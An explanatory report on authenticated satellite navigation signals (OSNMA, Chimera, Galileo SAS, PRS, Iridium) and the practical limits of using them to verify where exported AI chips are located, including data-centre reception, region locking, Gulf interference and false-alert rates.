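Practically no airliner can authenticate the navigation message because, as Humphreys said, aircraft receivers still use only the GPS signal L1 C/A, which has no authentication. The Service Centre said at the launch that OSNMA was being written into the standards for civil aviation receivers, and called this the first step towards adoption. Manufacturers then have to build and certify the equipment, and airlines have to install it.

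The European Union also restricts OSNMA to purposes that have no effect on the safety of human life, unless certified systems complement it. This rules out using OSNMA alone to guide an aircraft or steer a tanker through a strait.

Nobody has published a count of ships that use authentication. The many ships that use only L1 C/A would need a new receiver to benefit. Romania is among the first countries to require new patrol vessels to use positions based on authenticated Galileo data, which suggests that adoption at sea had barely begun by mid-2026. In June 2026, IALA, the international body for marine aids to navigation, was still introducing its members to the service in *Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* (2026). Authentication can therefore have done little to help the merchant ships whose positions appeared at airports and nuclear plants in the Gulf that year.

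## What do protected ranging codes and encrypted signals add?

OSNMA authenticates the navigation message but not the range, because the ranging code is public and anyone can reproduce it. *Semi-Assisted Signal Authentication based on Galileo ACAS* (2022) points out that the satellite cannot sign the range, because the range does not exist until the receiver measures it.

But the operator can make the code unpredictable, so nobody outside the system can produce the right pattern before the satellite transmits it. Scott, the GPS signal designer, proposed this for civil signals in 2003. American engineers want to replace a small share of the code's bits with secret ones and reveal them later. Galileo is encrypting one of its codes completely.

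### Chimera and the NTS-3 satellite

The American design is called Chimera, short for Chips Message Robust Authentication. ("Chips" here is the engineers' word for the bits of a ranging code and has nothing to do with processors.) The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed it for L1C, a newer civil signal that GPS satellites launched since 2018 carry. It works as follows:

1. The satellite replaces some of the bits in the ranging code with markers. Their places and values depend on a key that nobody outside the system has yet.
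2. The receiver tracks the signal as usual and stores the raw samples.
3. Over three minutes, the satellite sends a digitally signed navigation message. The receiver checks the signature with a public key and derives the marker key from the signed message.
4. The receiver works out where the markers should have been and looks for them in its stored samples.

Since the marker key comes from the signed message, finding the markers is evidence that both the message and the range are authentic. AFRL (2019) describes this as authenticating satellite orbit data and range measurements together.

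The markers hardly disturb ordinary receivers. If they made up a hypothetical 5% of the code, about half would match the public code by chance and half would not, so they would cancel out in a receiver not designed to use them. The receiver would lose 5% of the signal's amplitude, or about 10% of its power, and would still work.

The receiver cannot see a single marker because the signal's power is only about a hundredth of the noise's, which makes its amplitude a tenth. But if the receiver adds up *N* markers, the signal grows in proportion to *N* and the noise only in proportion to its square root:

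$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{0.1\,N}{\sqrt{N}} = 0.1\sqrt{N}$$

The L1C code runs at 1.023 million bits per second, so making 5% of them markers gives 51,150 markers a second. After one second, the sum is about 23 times the noise if the signal contains genuine markers and near zero if it doesn't. One second of recording is therefore plenty, and the receiver spends nearly all of the three minutes waiting for the signature. Chimera also has a faster mode, in which the receiver gets the marker keys every 1.5 or 6 seconds over another channel, such as the internet.

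Any such check applies only to signals already received. In *Spoofing-Resilient LiDAR-GPS Factor Graph Localization with Chimera Authentication* (2023), a study of self-driving vehicles, the vehicle compares GPS with a laser scanner until the authentication result arrives. If authentication fails, the vehicle discards its GPS measurements, navigates by the scanner alone and might pull over. A three-minute wait is long for a vehicle in traffic but hardly matters to a regulator who checks a stationary machine once a day.

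Chimera has reached a test satellite, NTS-3. *Space Force launches satellite to explore new GPS technology* (Albon, 2025) reports that NTS-3 launched in August 2025 as AFRL's first major navigation demonstration since 1977. The satellite reached geosynchronous orbit, and MeriTalk reported plans for around 100 experiments over the following year. That year has passed, and nobody seems to have published results from Chimera in orbit.

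Operational GPS satellites do not broadcast it. *Launch delays hamper near-term impact of GPS experimentation program* (Albon, 2025) reports that five months before the launch, the Space Force was still considering how to add NTS-3's technology to the GPS satellites it was ordering. A receiver needs four satellites with the feature in view, and GPS satellites stay in service for well over a decade, so users would wait many years even after a prompt decision.

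### Galileo's Signal Authentication Service

Galileo is closer to offering range authentication to the public. The European Commission originally planned to charge for it and give customers private keys. *Beyond OSNMA* (Fernandez-Hernandez, 2026) reports that engineers then developed a version that needs no private keys in receivers, and that in 2024 the EU decided to provide this version, now called the Signal Authentication Service (SAS), for free.

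SAS uses E6-C, a signal component that Galileo broadcasts on a different frequency from its main civil signals. The satellite encrypts the whole E6-C ranging code with a secret key, so the code never repeats and looks like noise to anyone without the key. Publishing that key would let anybody generate the signal, so the operators instead publish short extracts of the code, up to 16 milliseconds long. They encrypt each extract with an OSNMA key that Galileo has not yet broadcast.

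A receiver downloads the locked extracts from a server in advance. At the scheduled moment it records a few hundredths of a second of raw signal, and then it waits for the OSNMA key. Once it has verified the key *K*, it unlocks the extract:

$$K' = \mathrm{SHA256}(K), \qquad \text{extract} = \mathrm{AES}^{-1}_{K'}(\text{locked extract})$$

SHA256 is a one-way function, and AES⁻¹ is the decryption step of a standard cipher. The receiver then slides the extract along its recording, as it would slide a public code along a live signal. If the two line up, the recording contains the satellite's signal, and the point of alignment gives the time of arrival.

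In *First Galileo SAS Authenticated Time Solution* (Galan-Figueras, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), the wait between recording and key is 10 seconds, and the receiver can make a new check every 30 seconds, when Galileo releases the next key. The paper also shows that a 50-millisecond recording is long enough. A Galileo signal takes about 77 milliseconds to arrive from directly overhead and 93 from near the horizon, so extracts sent at the same time by different satellites can arrive about 15 milliseconds apart. The recording must also cover the 16 milliseconds of the extract itself and allow for clock errors.

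The receiver's requirements are modest. *Prototyping Galileo Signal Authentication Service* (Fernandez-Hernandez, Winkel and colleagues, 2026) calculates the storage needed for ten satellites and 8-millisecond extracts. The code has 5,115 bits per millisecond, so one check needs 10 × 8 × 5,115 = 409,200 bits, or about 51 kilobytes. Checking every 30 seconds for a day takes about 147 megabytes. The receiver also needs an antenna and radio that can pick up the E6 frequency, and a trusted clock accurate to within a few seconds. It can currently download extracts for at most the next seven days.

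Until now, receivers could use E6-C to help track Galileo's free high-accuracy service. Encrypting the code removes that aid until the next generation of satellites.

OSNMA's 40-bit tag either matches or does not, whereas a receiver looking for an extract in a noisy recording has to decide how strong a match to accept. The threshold has to be high enough to reject false ranges but low enough to accept real ones. *Spoofing Missed-Detection Bounds for PRF GNSS Ranging Authentication Under AWGN Models* (2025) gives limits on how often a false range could pass, and applies them to E6-C.

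#### Two satellites, then five

Two Galileo satellites have broadcast the encrypted signal permanently since 3 December 2025. They sit on opposite sides of the same elongated orbit, so a receiver can pick up at most one at a time. One satellite is too few to compute a position, but it is enough to compute the time if the receiver's position is already known, because the clock error is then the only unknown in the range equation.

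Galan-Figueras and colleagues did this with an antenna near Leuven, Belgium, whose position they had surveyed. Using four recording sessions, they measured a fixed delay of 5.366 microseconds inside their own equipment, which would cause a range error of 1.6 kilometres if ignored. In a fifth session, a 210-minute satellite pass on 9 September 2026, the remaining error was 20 nanoseconds, or 6 metres. This is about what one would expect from a single satellite on one frequency, so protecting the code did not visibly reduce its precision.

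A chip regulator has the reverse problem, because the chip's position is in doubt. With only one satellite, a wrong position still fits the measurement, with a different clock error.

In the two-hour test on 16 September, five satellites transmitted the encrypted signal over Europe. Some of the receivers were at Jammertest in Norway, and ESA reports that the encrypted signal stayed reliable under the interference there. ESA's announcement does not include the accuracy of the positions. With five satellites, a receiver has only one spare measurement for checking whether the ranges agree.

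ESA's head of engineering for Galileo, Joerg Hahn, said that with both services "users will know they can trust the position their device is showing". That is a fair description for a driver or a ship's officer, but it doesn't apply to a regulator, who is not looking at the device.

SAS is not yet a public service. In August 2026 the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* set out a plan to encrypt E6-C on all but three satellites within the year. There seems to have been no notice since then that encryption has begun. Fernandez-Hernandez's slides give early 2027 for a first declaration of service, while ESA says only that validation will take place that year. The first phase was due in 2024, so the programme has already slipped, and 2027 is a safer estimate than early 2027.

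### Signals for governments only

Armed forces solved this problem long ago by encrypting the ranging code and giving the key to their own receivers. A receiver with the key generates the code itself and compares it with the live signal, without waiting for anything to be published. GPS does this with M-code and Galileo with the Public Regulated Service (PRS). Each protects both the range and the navigation message.

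M-code is for the US military and its allies. Strout's *BAE Systems to deliver first M-Code GPS User Equipment to Germany* (2021) reports that Germany was to be the first foreign recipient of M-code receivers and that the Space Force said other agreements were in the works. The first satellite able to send M-code launched in 2005, but SatNews' *GAO Report Finds Full Deployment of Secure Military GPS Receivers Delayed* (2026) puts full deployment of the receivers at 2049 or beyond.

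Galileo's Public Regulated Service (PRS) is for users whom EU governments authorise, such as police, border guards and armed forces. *Europe's Galileo Secure Service Start Slips* (Wall) reports that the EU delayed declaring PRS operational from the end of 2025 to 2026, and that the satellites and ground systems were ready but some paperwork was not. EUSPA reorganised itself from 1 July 2026 partly to deliver the service's first operational phase (EUSPA, 2026). The EU does not appear to have declared that phase yet.

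Neither signal suits a general check on exported AI chips. Each receiver contains a secret that would let its owner generate the protected code, so governments control who gets one and how they store it. Nobody is likely to put such receivers in hundreds of commercial data centres, some of which the regulator distrusts. SAS avoids this problem because its receivers hold no confidential keys. However, this also means that a SAS receiver has no secret to prove its identity, so that proof has to come from somewhere else.

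### Signals from low orbit

The communications company Iridium flies its satellites at about 780 kilometres, roughly 26 times closer to the ground than navigation satellites. A signal sent with the same power towards the receiver would therefore arrive about 650 times stronger, which would make it harder to jam and let it reach further into buildings.

Iridium sells a time and location service that uses its satellites. The signals are cryptographically protected, and subscribers' receivers can verify them. Positions are typically accurate to tens of metres instead of a few, partly because a receiver can usually pick up only one or two Iridium satellites at once and has to work out its position over several minutes as they cross the sky. That would be more than accurate enough to tell Gdańsk from Kaliningrad.

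Each Iridium satellite also covers the ground with 48 beams, each several hundred kilometres wide, and can send different codes in different beams. Unlike Galileo's navigation message, the codes a receiver picks up therefore depend roughly on where it is, which helps in proving its location. The location is coarse, though, because two cities 100 kilometres apart will often be in the same beam.

Iridium controls the service, so a regulator who relied on it would depend on one company's prices, coverage decisions and willingness to keep it running. GPS and Galileo are free, and their operators cannot cancel an individual user's access to the civil signals.

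Newer companies are designing satellites for navigation from the start. Xona, an American firm, put secret changes into the ranging code of its test satellite Pulsar-0, similar to Chimera's markers. *World's First Authenticated Satellite Pseudorange from Orbit* (2025) reports that researchers verified a range from the satellite and tested the method against injected false signals. They put its strength at 32 bits or more, so a guess would succeed at most once in about 4.3 billion attempts. Both this result and Galileo's can be called firsts, because the Leuven result was a time computed from a satellite in one of the global systems.

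In March 2026 ESA launched the first two satellites of Celeste, its low-orbit navigation test. On 27 August one of them transmitted test positioning signals that follow the 5G mobile phone standard, and ESA is analysing the recordings (ESA, 2026). The test did not cover authentication.

In *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* (The Maritime Executive), the engineer Zak Kassas argues that receivers can compute positions from the ordinary transmissions of communications satellites such as Starlink, without the operator's involvement. This could help a ship that has lost GPS, but it is less useful to a verifier because an operator that takes no part in the positioning guarantees nothing about it.

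The main systems compare as follows in late 2026:

| System | What it protects | Wait before a check is complete | Who may use it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimera on GPS L1C | range and message | 3 minutes, or seconds with keys from another channel | anyone, once GPS carries it | test satellite only |
| Galileo SAS on E6-C | range (OSNMA covers the message) | about 10 seconds | anyone, free | in testing, service expected in 2027 |
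| GPS M-code | range and message | none | US and allied forces | on air, receivers far behind |
| Galileo PRS | range and message | none | authorised government users | first operational phase pending |
| Iridium time and location | timing signal and its data | none, but minutes for a first position | paying subscribers | in service |

### Can a distant party check a position?

All these signals help a receiver check its own position. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) want chip owners to be able to give others evidence that their chips have not gone to restricted buyers. That evidence has to convince someone who is not at the receiver.

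The location signature that Denning and MacDoran proposed in 1996 already contained the essential idea. It consists of the raw measurements from which a receiver would compute its coordinates, rather than the coordinates themselves, which are easy to type in. A server with its own satellite receiver compares these measurements with its own and works out the device's position relative to the server.

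They thought nobody could invent a convincing signature because the measurements contain small, unpredictable variations and each signature goes stale within milliseconds. Some of the variation came from satellites drifting slightly off their predicted orbits, and the rest came from secret errors that the US government deliberately added to the civil GPS signal at the time. The government stopped adding them in May 2000, which removed part of the scheme's protection. After that, the signature was only a measurement of public codes, with the weaknesses that Becker and colleagues pointed out in 2010.

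#### Samples instead of measurements

Scott's 2003 proposal offered a better source of unpredictability. The satellite puts secret bits into its ranging code and the operator reveals them later, so a receiver has to store raw samples of the signal until it can check them. Those samples contain a pattern that nobody outside the system could have produced in advance. Scott saw that a remote party could use them as well as the receiver's own user.

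Researchers could try this with existing satellites, because GPS already broadcasts an encrypted military code on the same frequency as the civil one. A civil receiver cannot read the military code but can record it. If two receivers record the signal from the same satellite, their recordings contain the same hidden pattern under different noise, and a computer can look for the match without the code. One can be a trusted receiver at a known place and the other the device being checked. Lo, De Lorenzo and colleagues described the approach in *Signal Authentication* (2009).

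Psiaki, O'Hanlon and colleagues tested dual-receiver correlation on recordings of real spoofing in *GPS Spoofing Detection via Dual-Receiver Correlation of Military Signals* (2013). Comparing the raw recordings took 1.2 seconds of signal to detect the spoofing. A version that uses the publicly known structure of the military code needed 0.2 seconds or less. Their receiver was cheap and narrow-band and lost much of the military signal, so the method does not need special hardware, but it does need a trusted receiver recording the same satellites at the same time.

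A device that sends signal samples to a server can be very simple. Liu and colleagues showed in *Energy Efficient GPS Sensing with Cloud Offloading* (2012) that the server can compute a position from a few milliseconds of raw GPS signal. They wanted to save battery power, not detect cheating, and used only the public codes.

SAS combines the two ideas. The Leuven receiver recorded snapshots, and the researchers did the cryptographic checks afterwards on a computer. Each 50-millisecond snapshot takes 250 kilobytes, so it would be easy to send to a server. Any third party can do the processing without a government key or a contract with the satellite operator, and *SASlib*, by Terris-Gallego, Sarda-Marti and colleagues, provides free software for it.

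PRS offers another route, in which the verifier holds the secret keys and the device needs none. Rügamer and colleagues at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits proposed in 2014 that an ordinary device record a short piece of the PRS signal and that an authorised server use the keys to check it. This avoids the obstacle to giving companies PRS receivers, because only the server's operator needs authorisation, but a government would have to run the server or approve whoever does.

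Server-side checking removes one of the five links in the regulator's chain of trust. The regulator's own server solves the range equations, so the regulator no longer has to trust the receiver's calculation. It still has to trust that the samples are what they appear to be.

#### What a recording leaves open

The server computes the position of an antenna. Becker and colleagues' objection to passive methods applies to encrypted signals as well as public ones. Neither kind of signal can show who controls the antenna or what is connected to it.

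Whether the samples are fresh is also an open question. SAS and Chimera protect a signal only until its key is released, so a recording is good evidence only if the verifier can tell that it existed before then. That can mean within about ten seconds for SAS and about three minutes for Chimera's slower mode. A regulator with a live connection could demand samples in that time, but one who received a file the next morning would be relying on the holder's equipment for the time of the recording, much as with a stored OSNMA tag.

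Even a prompt reply over a network dates the recording only to within tens of milliseconds. Light travels thousands of kilometres in that time, and a position depends on timing differences of less than a microsecond. A server that has confirmed when the samples were recorded therefore still has to establish where the antenna was.

The people building SAS do not rely on the encrypted code alone. Galan-Figueras and colleagues assume that the antenna's position is trustworthy, and their experiment does not cover advanced replay. They note that a receiver can check for unusual signal power and for traces of a second copy of the signal. The Commission's prototype receiver checks for both. It also has its own clock and a motion sensor, and it compares the E6 signal with Galileo's main civil signal.

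A distant server could repeat some of these checks on the samples it receives, such as searching for a second copy of the signal. Signal power would be harder to judge, because the receiver adjusts its own amplification and the server would have to trust the reported setting. The clock and motion sensor are inside the holder's equipment, so their readings are only as trustworthy as that equipment's protection against tampering.

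## What would follow if a scheme for AI chips relied on satellite positioning?

Even an authenticated signal has to reach a receiver, and AI chips run in metal racks, usually in halls without windows. A scheme that relied on satellite positioning would need an antenna placed where it can receive the signal, a way to connect that antenna to particular chips, and a rule for what happens when no position is available.

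### Reception inside a data centre

Stone (1997), in *Electromagnetic Signal Attenuation in Construction Materials*, measured for NIST, the US standards institute, how much power a radio signal loses in building materials. Stone set each specimen against an opening in a metal barrier, with a transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other. At 1.5 gigahertz, close to the frequency of the main civil GPS signal, the losses were:

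| Material | Loss in decibels | Share of the power that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Plasterboard | 1 | 80% |
| Glass | 1 to 4 | 80% to 40% |
| Bricks and roofing tiles | 5 to 31 | 30% to 0.1% |
| Concrete | 12 to 43 | 6% to 0.005% |
| Reinforced concrete | 29 to 33 | 0.1% to 0.05% |

Outdoors, a GPS signal has only about a hundredth of the power of the noise. Behind reinforced concrete that weakens it by 30 decibels, it has about a hundred-thousandth. A receiver can compensate for a weaker signal by adding it up over a longer time, but a 30-decibel loss requires at least a thousand times as long.

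A good satellite receiver can find its position to within about ten metres in many ordinary houses and offices. *On the use of GNSS for Automatic Detection of Attenuating Environments* (2020) found that a device at one indoor location used about as many satellites as it did outdoors. However, the signals were weaker. A fair share of the outdoor signals had a strength relative to noise above 30 dB-Hz, but none of the indoor ones did. Interference disrupts weaker signals more easily.

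Satellite reception is harder to get in data halls. One engineer on the mailing list of NANOG, an association of North American network operators, built time servers with small GPS receivers for under $150 each, hoping to avoid running cables from the roof, but found that most places in a data centre with good power and network connections did not have good enough GPS reception. In another NANOG discussion, the advice was to rent a spot on the roof and run a cable to the rack, because an antenna inside the building would not work. These are practitioners' experiences, not measurements, but they are consistent with IAPS's doubts about reception among the racks.

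Many data centres already have satellite antennas on the roof, because large computer systems need clocks that agree and GPS is a cheap source of accurate time. Equinix's *I need to install a GPS antenna for timing services* (2022) describes the process in a shared data centre, where the customer reserves roof space for the antenna and installs a cable from there to its own equipment.

Meta (2022) describes a larger installation. Its antennas need an open view of the sky and feed a machine Meta calls a Time Appliance, which sends the time to other computers over the network. Meta also tested sending the satellite signal from the antenna through optical fibre, which can carry it for several kilometres without amplifiers.

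A scheme could therefore get good reception from hardware that data centres know how to install. It might not even need an antenna on the roof. In *Measuring the Timing Accuracy of Satellite Time and Location (STL) Receivers*, Johnson, Novick and Lombardi put the signal of Iridium's time and location service at 1,000 times the strength of GPS at ground level. That 30-decibel difference is about equal to the signal loss Stone found through reinforced concrete.

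Iridium (2026) cites a 50-day NIST test of a receiver with an indoor antenna. Averaged over a day, the receiver's time varied by less than 3 nanoseconds, compared with less than 2 for a GPS clock with an outdoor antenna. Iridium sells the service and advertises it in *Data Centers* as a way to avoid cables to the roof. The test measured timekeeping, not positioning, and the result may not hold for an antenna among metal racks. It is still good evidence that a signal from low orbit can be usable indoors.

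### From the antenna to the chip

Meta designed each Time Appliance to serve up to a million computers. If the appliance also passed on its antenna's position, all of those computers would report the antenna's coordinates. A regulator could use these to locate a particular computer only if it already knew that the computer was in the building below the antenna.

A computer can get the right time from a shared antenna over a network by measuring how long the message took and correcting for the delay. Coordinates sent the same way still give the location of the antenna, not the computer.

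The chip could sign the position with a private key that its owner cannot read, and O'Gara and colleagues want every AI chip to contain such a key. Like attestation, the signature would prove which chip had received the coordinates but not that the chip was near the antenna, because the chip took no part in measuring the position.

In delay-based location verification, by contrast, landmark servers time the chip's own reply. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) shows how closely that reply has to be tied to the chip. For rented processors that do not offer attestation, it replaces the secret key with a physical fingerprint, the pattern of small delays between the parts of one particular processor. The reply to each challenge depends on that pattern, so another processor elsewhere should not be able to answer in its place.

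A satellite broadcasts to everyone and receives no reply that could be tied to a chip's fingerprint or key. The link between a satellite position and a particular chip therefore has to come from the equipment between the antenna and the chip, which the chip's holder owns.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the chip's key the main weakness of remote location checks, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be elsewhere. Their low-tech alternative is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This would tie each chip to a building whose address the inspectors know, so a satellite receiver would be nearly redundant.

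Mark Tehranipoor, a professor at the University of Florida and co-founder of the security company Caspia Technologies, describes another approach in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, in which systems regularly check whether their neighbours are still there. Anyone who wanted to move one system unnoticed would have to move all its neighbours with it. But, he says, "you don't know exactly where they are, but you know they're together."

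### The published arguments for and against

IAPS rejected satellite positioning for AI chips in 2024, except where the holder has little reason to cheat. Besides reception problems, it argued that ordinary GPS is easy to falsify, and it considered two fixes. Receivers that resist spoofing typically need extra parts, such as several antennas or a gyroscope, which are unlikely to fit on an AI chip. Encrypted signals were either undeveloped or reserved for military use. IAPS thought both might become good enough with more research, but could not see who would pay for that research.

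O'Gara and colleagues were more hopeful in 2025. They accept that plain GPS can be spoofed, but suggest that OSNMA or Iridium's service may offer better protection. Chip owners or users would install the antennas, and whoever ran the scheme would pay for the satellite services. A secure clock near the chip would help against replay attacks. They see satellite methods as a complement to internet-based checks, or even a substitute, especially for chips close to the border of a country under export controls, where internet timing may be too imprecise.

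Some of IAPS's objections have weakened since 2024. Galileo's encrypted ranging code is due to be free for anyone to use, so encrypted signals will no longer be limited to armed forces. The lack of space on the chip doesn't matter if the antenna and receiver are elsewhere in the building.

However, a roof antenna gives up the main advantage of a receiver inside the chip, which would move with the chip but get almost no signal in a data hall. The roof antenna gets the signal, but somebody has to prove which chips are underneath it. O'Gara and colleagues don't explain how to do this when the owner installs the antenna. The clock they propose would help to show when a signal arrived, but not which building the chip was in.

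Their case also depends on satellite links being secure enough and affordable, which they list as an open question. Accuracy near borders mostly helps an honest company show that it is on the permitted side, because a holder who has carried a chip across the border can leave the antenna behind.

Later papers have mostly reached the same conclusion as IAPS. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates delay-based checks as harder to spoof than GPS. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, list six location checks that could be in use within about a year, and satellite positioning isn't one of them. The second paper isn't independent of IAPS, because Grunewald works there and the paper relies on IAPS's earlier study.

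Some critics oppose location tracking of any kind. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that putting GPS parts or beacons in chips would make the chips vulnerable to manipulation and attack. A receiver on the roof would avoid part of this problem, though the chip would still need a way to accept and report its position. The article also argues that location means little without context, because a processor in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is correct, but it applies to every location check, so it is not a reason to prefer one method over another.

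Precision can be a drawback. To enforce an export rule, a regulator usually needs to know which country a chip is in, but a satellite receiver locates the particular building. IAPS notes that very precise locations raise privacy concerns, and Semiconductor Engineering reports that customers are not always happy with satellite tracking in chips.

### When a position is missing or looks wrong

If a chip reported no position, a regulator could ignore the gap, investigate it or restrict the chip. Ignoring gaps would spare honest owners, who will have many of them. Equinix says antennas are commonly knocked out of place or disconnected by accident. It was promoting its own time service as an alternative, so it had a reason to stress the problem, but the claim is plausible. However, if gaps had no consequences, a dishonest holder could report nothing.

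Investigating gaps would take up the regulator's time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that an anomaly in a routine check should lead to a video inspection or a visit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for it for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald don't think this would fully make up its shortage of resources. BIS could therefore follow up only a limited number of alerts.

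The strictest response is region locking, which IAPS defines as completely disabling a chip whose location cannot be verified. It compares this to printer cartridges that work only in printers from the same region. A milder response would let the chip keep working but slow its data exchange with other chips until its owner explained the problem. This might still be a harsh restriction for a company training a large model, because training depends on fast connections between thousands of chips.

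O'Gara and colleagues also discuss chips that need a renewable licence. Each licence would cover a set amount of computing, after which the chip would slow down or stop. If a regulator renewed licences only for chips with a verified position, a short gap in verification would do no harm, but a long one would eventually have the same effect as a lock.

#### Hundreds of Porsches that would not start

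In late November 2025, Porsche owners in Moscow, Krasnodar and other Russian cities found that their engines shut down or would not start. The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025) attributes the failures to a factory-installed security module linked to satellites. According to the security company Bitdefender, when the module lost its satellite connection, the car reacted as if someone were trying to steal it.

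Nobody has publicly established why the connection failed. A representative of Rolf, Russia's largest dealer group, said someone might have done it deliberately, but there is no evidence of this. heise's *Porsche in Russia* reports that Porsche AG denied responsibility because the system was a version specific to Russia. Some owners got their cars going again by switching off or restarting the module, and others by disconnecting the battery for up to ten hours.

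The comparison with AI chips is imperfect, because the module's satellite link may have carried messages rather than positions. But a region-locked chip would also treat a lost connection as evidence of theft, which gives even owners with nothing to hide a good reason to disable the security module.

#### Who would control the lock?

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a technology policy think tank, supports location verification but distinguishes it from geofencing, which restricts chips outside an approved area. He told Semiconductor Engineering that verification doesn't really add a new way to attack a chip, whereas a remote shutdown does. Whoever holds that power might use it unilaterally, and someone else might gain access to it. According to AI Frontiers, secure geofencing may also require more extensive changes to the chips.

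Ansari considers the main objection political. Many governments would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign power could switch off. Researchers have proposed requiring several countries to agree before a shutdown, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

Current US proposals do not include region locking in their first stage. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Chip Security Act would require location verification first, and officials would then study further measures, including limits on what a chip can do. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, stresses that location verification can work without kill switches.

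A lock that depended on satellite positions would also stop the wrong chips. IAPS points out that a holder could deceive a region-locked chip with a false GPS signal, and regulators would have no way of knowing, so the chip would keep working in a forbidden country. If an honest owner's antenna were jammed, the chip would stop working because it would have no position to report.

### Data centres in the Gulf

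This matters most in the Gulf, which is a major site for new AI data centres and the region with the most recorded interference. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and its partners said they would build 1 gigawatt of it and open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, planned 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. In November 2025 the department authorised Humain and the Emirati company G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors.

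All these plans date from before the Iran war, during which hundreds of ships a day, and at times more than 1,000, lost their positions or received false ones. Nobody seems to have published measurements from the roofs of data centres in the region. The ship and aircraft counts may overstate the problem for a site well inland, where fewer transmitters reach a receiver on the ground. A roof antenna needs an open view of the sky, so one near the coast could be about as exposed as a ship at anchor. Governments in the region also seem to disrupt satellite signals to protect important sites from drones, and those sites might include large data centres.

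Data centres can cope with losing satellite time. When one of Meta's Time Appliances loses the signal, it relies on its own clock, and the computers that use it immediately switch to another appliance. Engineers have worked to remove the dependence on the satellite signal. A region lock would bring it back, and the chips could not switch to another source.

False positions could do more harm than missing ones. Interference in the Gulf has made ships appear to be in Iranian ports. If it did the same to the antenna of a data centre in Abu Dhabi, every chip that relied on that antenna would appear to be in Iran, which is under strict US export controls. Authenticating the navigation message would let the receiver reject some of these signals, but it would then have no position, and a location-locked chip would still stop working.

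A timing receiver can avoid this problem because its antenna doesn't move. Once it knows its position accurately enough, it can treat that position as fixed and use the satellites only for time. This solution would not work for a chip regulator, because the receiver would report its stored position regardless of the satellite signals.

The regulator could allow a grace period and lock a chip only after, say, seven days without a valid position. As an invented example, suppose that on any given day 15% of honest sites have no position. If the failures were independent from day to day, the chance that a site failed seven times in a row would be

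$$0.15^7 \approx 0.0000017$$

or about one in 600,000. But failures caused by interference aren't independent. In the Gulf the interference has continued for months and returns to the same places, so many of the sites that fail on Monday would also fail on Tuesday. A longer grace period would help them, but it would give a diverted chip the same extra time to work.

### How many alerts would be real?

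If a missing or suspicious position led to an investigation instead of a lock, the cost would depend on how many alerts were false. Suppose, in another invented example, that a regulator monitors 1,000 sites, of which 20 hold diverted chips, and the check flags 18 of those 20. Interference also causes it to flag 15% of the other 980 sites, which is 147. Of the resulting 165 alerts, 18, or 11%, would be for sites that hold diverted chips.

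If interference affected only 1% of honest sites, about 10 of them would be flagged, and 65% of the regulator's 28 alerts would be real. The check would be equally good at finding diverted chips in both cases, with only the amount of interference differing.

In general, if *d* is the share of sites with diverted chips, *h* the share of those that the check flags, and *f* the share of honest sites that it flags by mistake, then

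$$P(\text{diverted}\mid\text{alert}) = \frac{dh}{dh+(1-d)f}$$

With these numbers, half the alerts are real when *f* is about 1.8%. Above that, most investigations are of honest owners.

So far the example assumes that diverted sites do little to hide. Now suppose that most of them report a false position in a permitted place, so that the check flags only 2 of the 20:

| Honest sites flagged | Diverted sites flagged | Total alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
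|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 of 20 | 28 | 65% |
| 15% | 18 of 20 | 165 | 11% |
| 1% | 2 of 20 | 12 | 17% |
| 15% | 2 of 20 | 149 | 1.3% |

In the last row, the check is worse than having none. Since 20 of the 1,000 sites hold diverted chips, a randomly chosen site has a 2% chance of being one of them, but a flagged site has only a 1.3% chance. An honest site under interference would be more likely to be flagged than a diverted site sending a convincing false report, so the alerts would direct inspectors away from the diverted chips.

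In the second row, 11% of the alerts are for diverted sites, which is high enough to help decide where to send inspectors. If BIS could investigate 30 sites a year, it would find about three diverted ones by choosing from the alerts, compared with fewer than one by choosing at random. But 11% is far too low to justify shutting down chips automatically, because 147 honest sites would stop working along with the 18 diverted ones.

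The regulator could try to remove false alerts by discarding those from areas where many sites fail together, much as EASA recognises jamming from problems that aircraft share. Suppose that 140 of the 147 honest sites with alerts are in one jammed region, along with 9 of the 18 diverted sites. If the regulator discards all alerts from that region, 16 remain and 9 of them, or 56%, are real. But the regulator would also ignore the 9 diverted sites in the jammed region for as long as the interference lasts.

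O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if internet timing measurements can't rule out a restricted location, regulators could assume that the chip is there. This makes sense when the holder is the most likely cause of the uncertainty. Applied to satellite checks, the same rule would count against honest owners in the Gulf, where the most likely cause of a missing position is often a third party's transmitter that they can do nothing about.

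## Which methods do current rules and proposals for AI chips use?

US officials have so far looked for diverted chips mainly through documents, informants and visits. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner interviews Jacob Feldgoise, who studies chip smuggling at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise says BIS, the agency that enforces the export controls, uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and checks on buyers abroad.

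These methods and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. One estimate puts the number of advanced AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 at more than 450,000. Such totals depend heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. The true total is twice the known total if half goes undetected, and ten times if 90% does.

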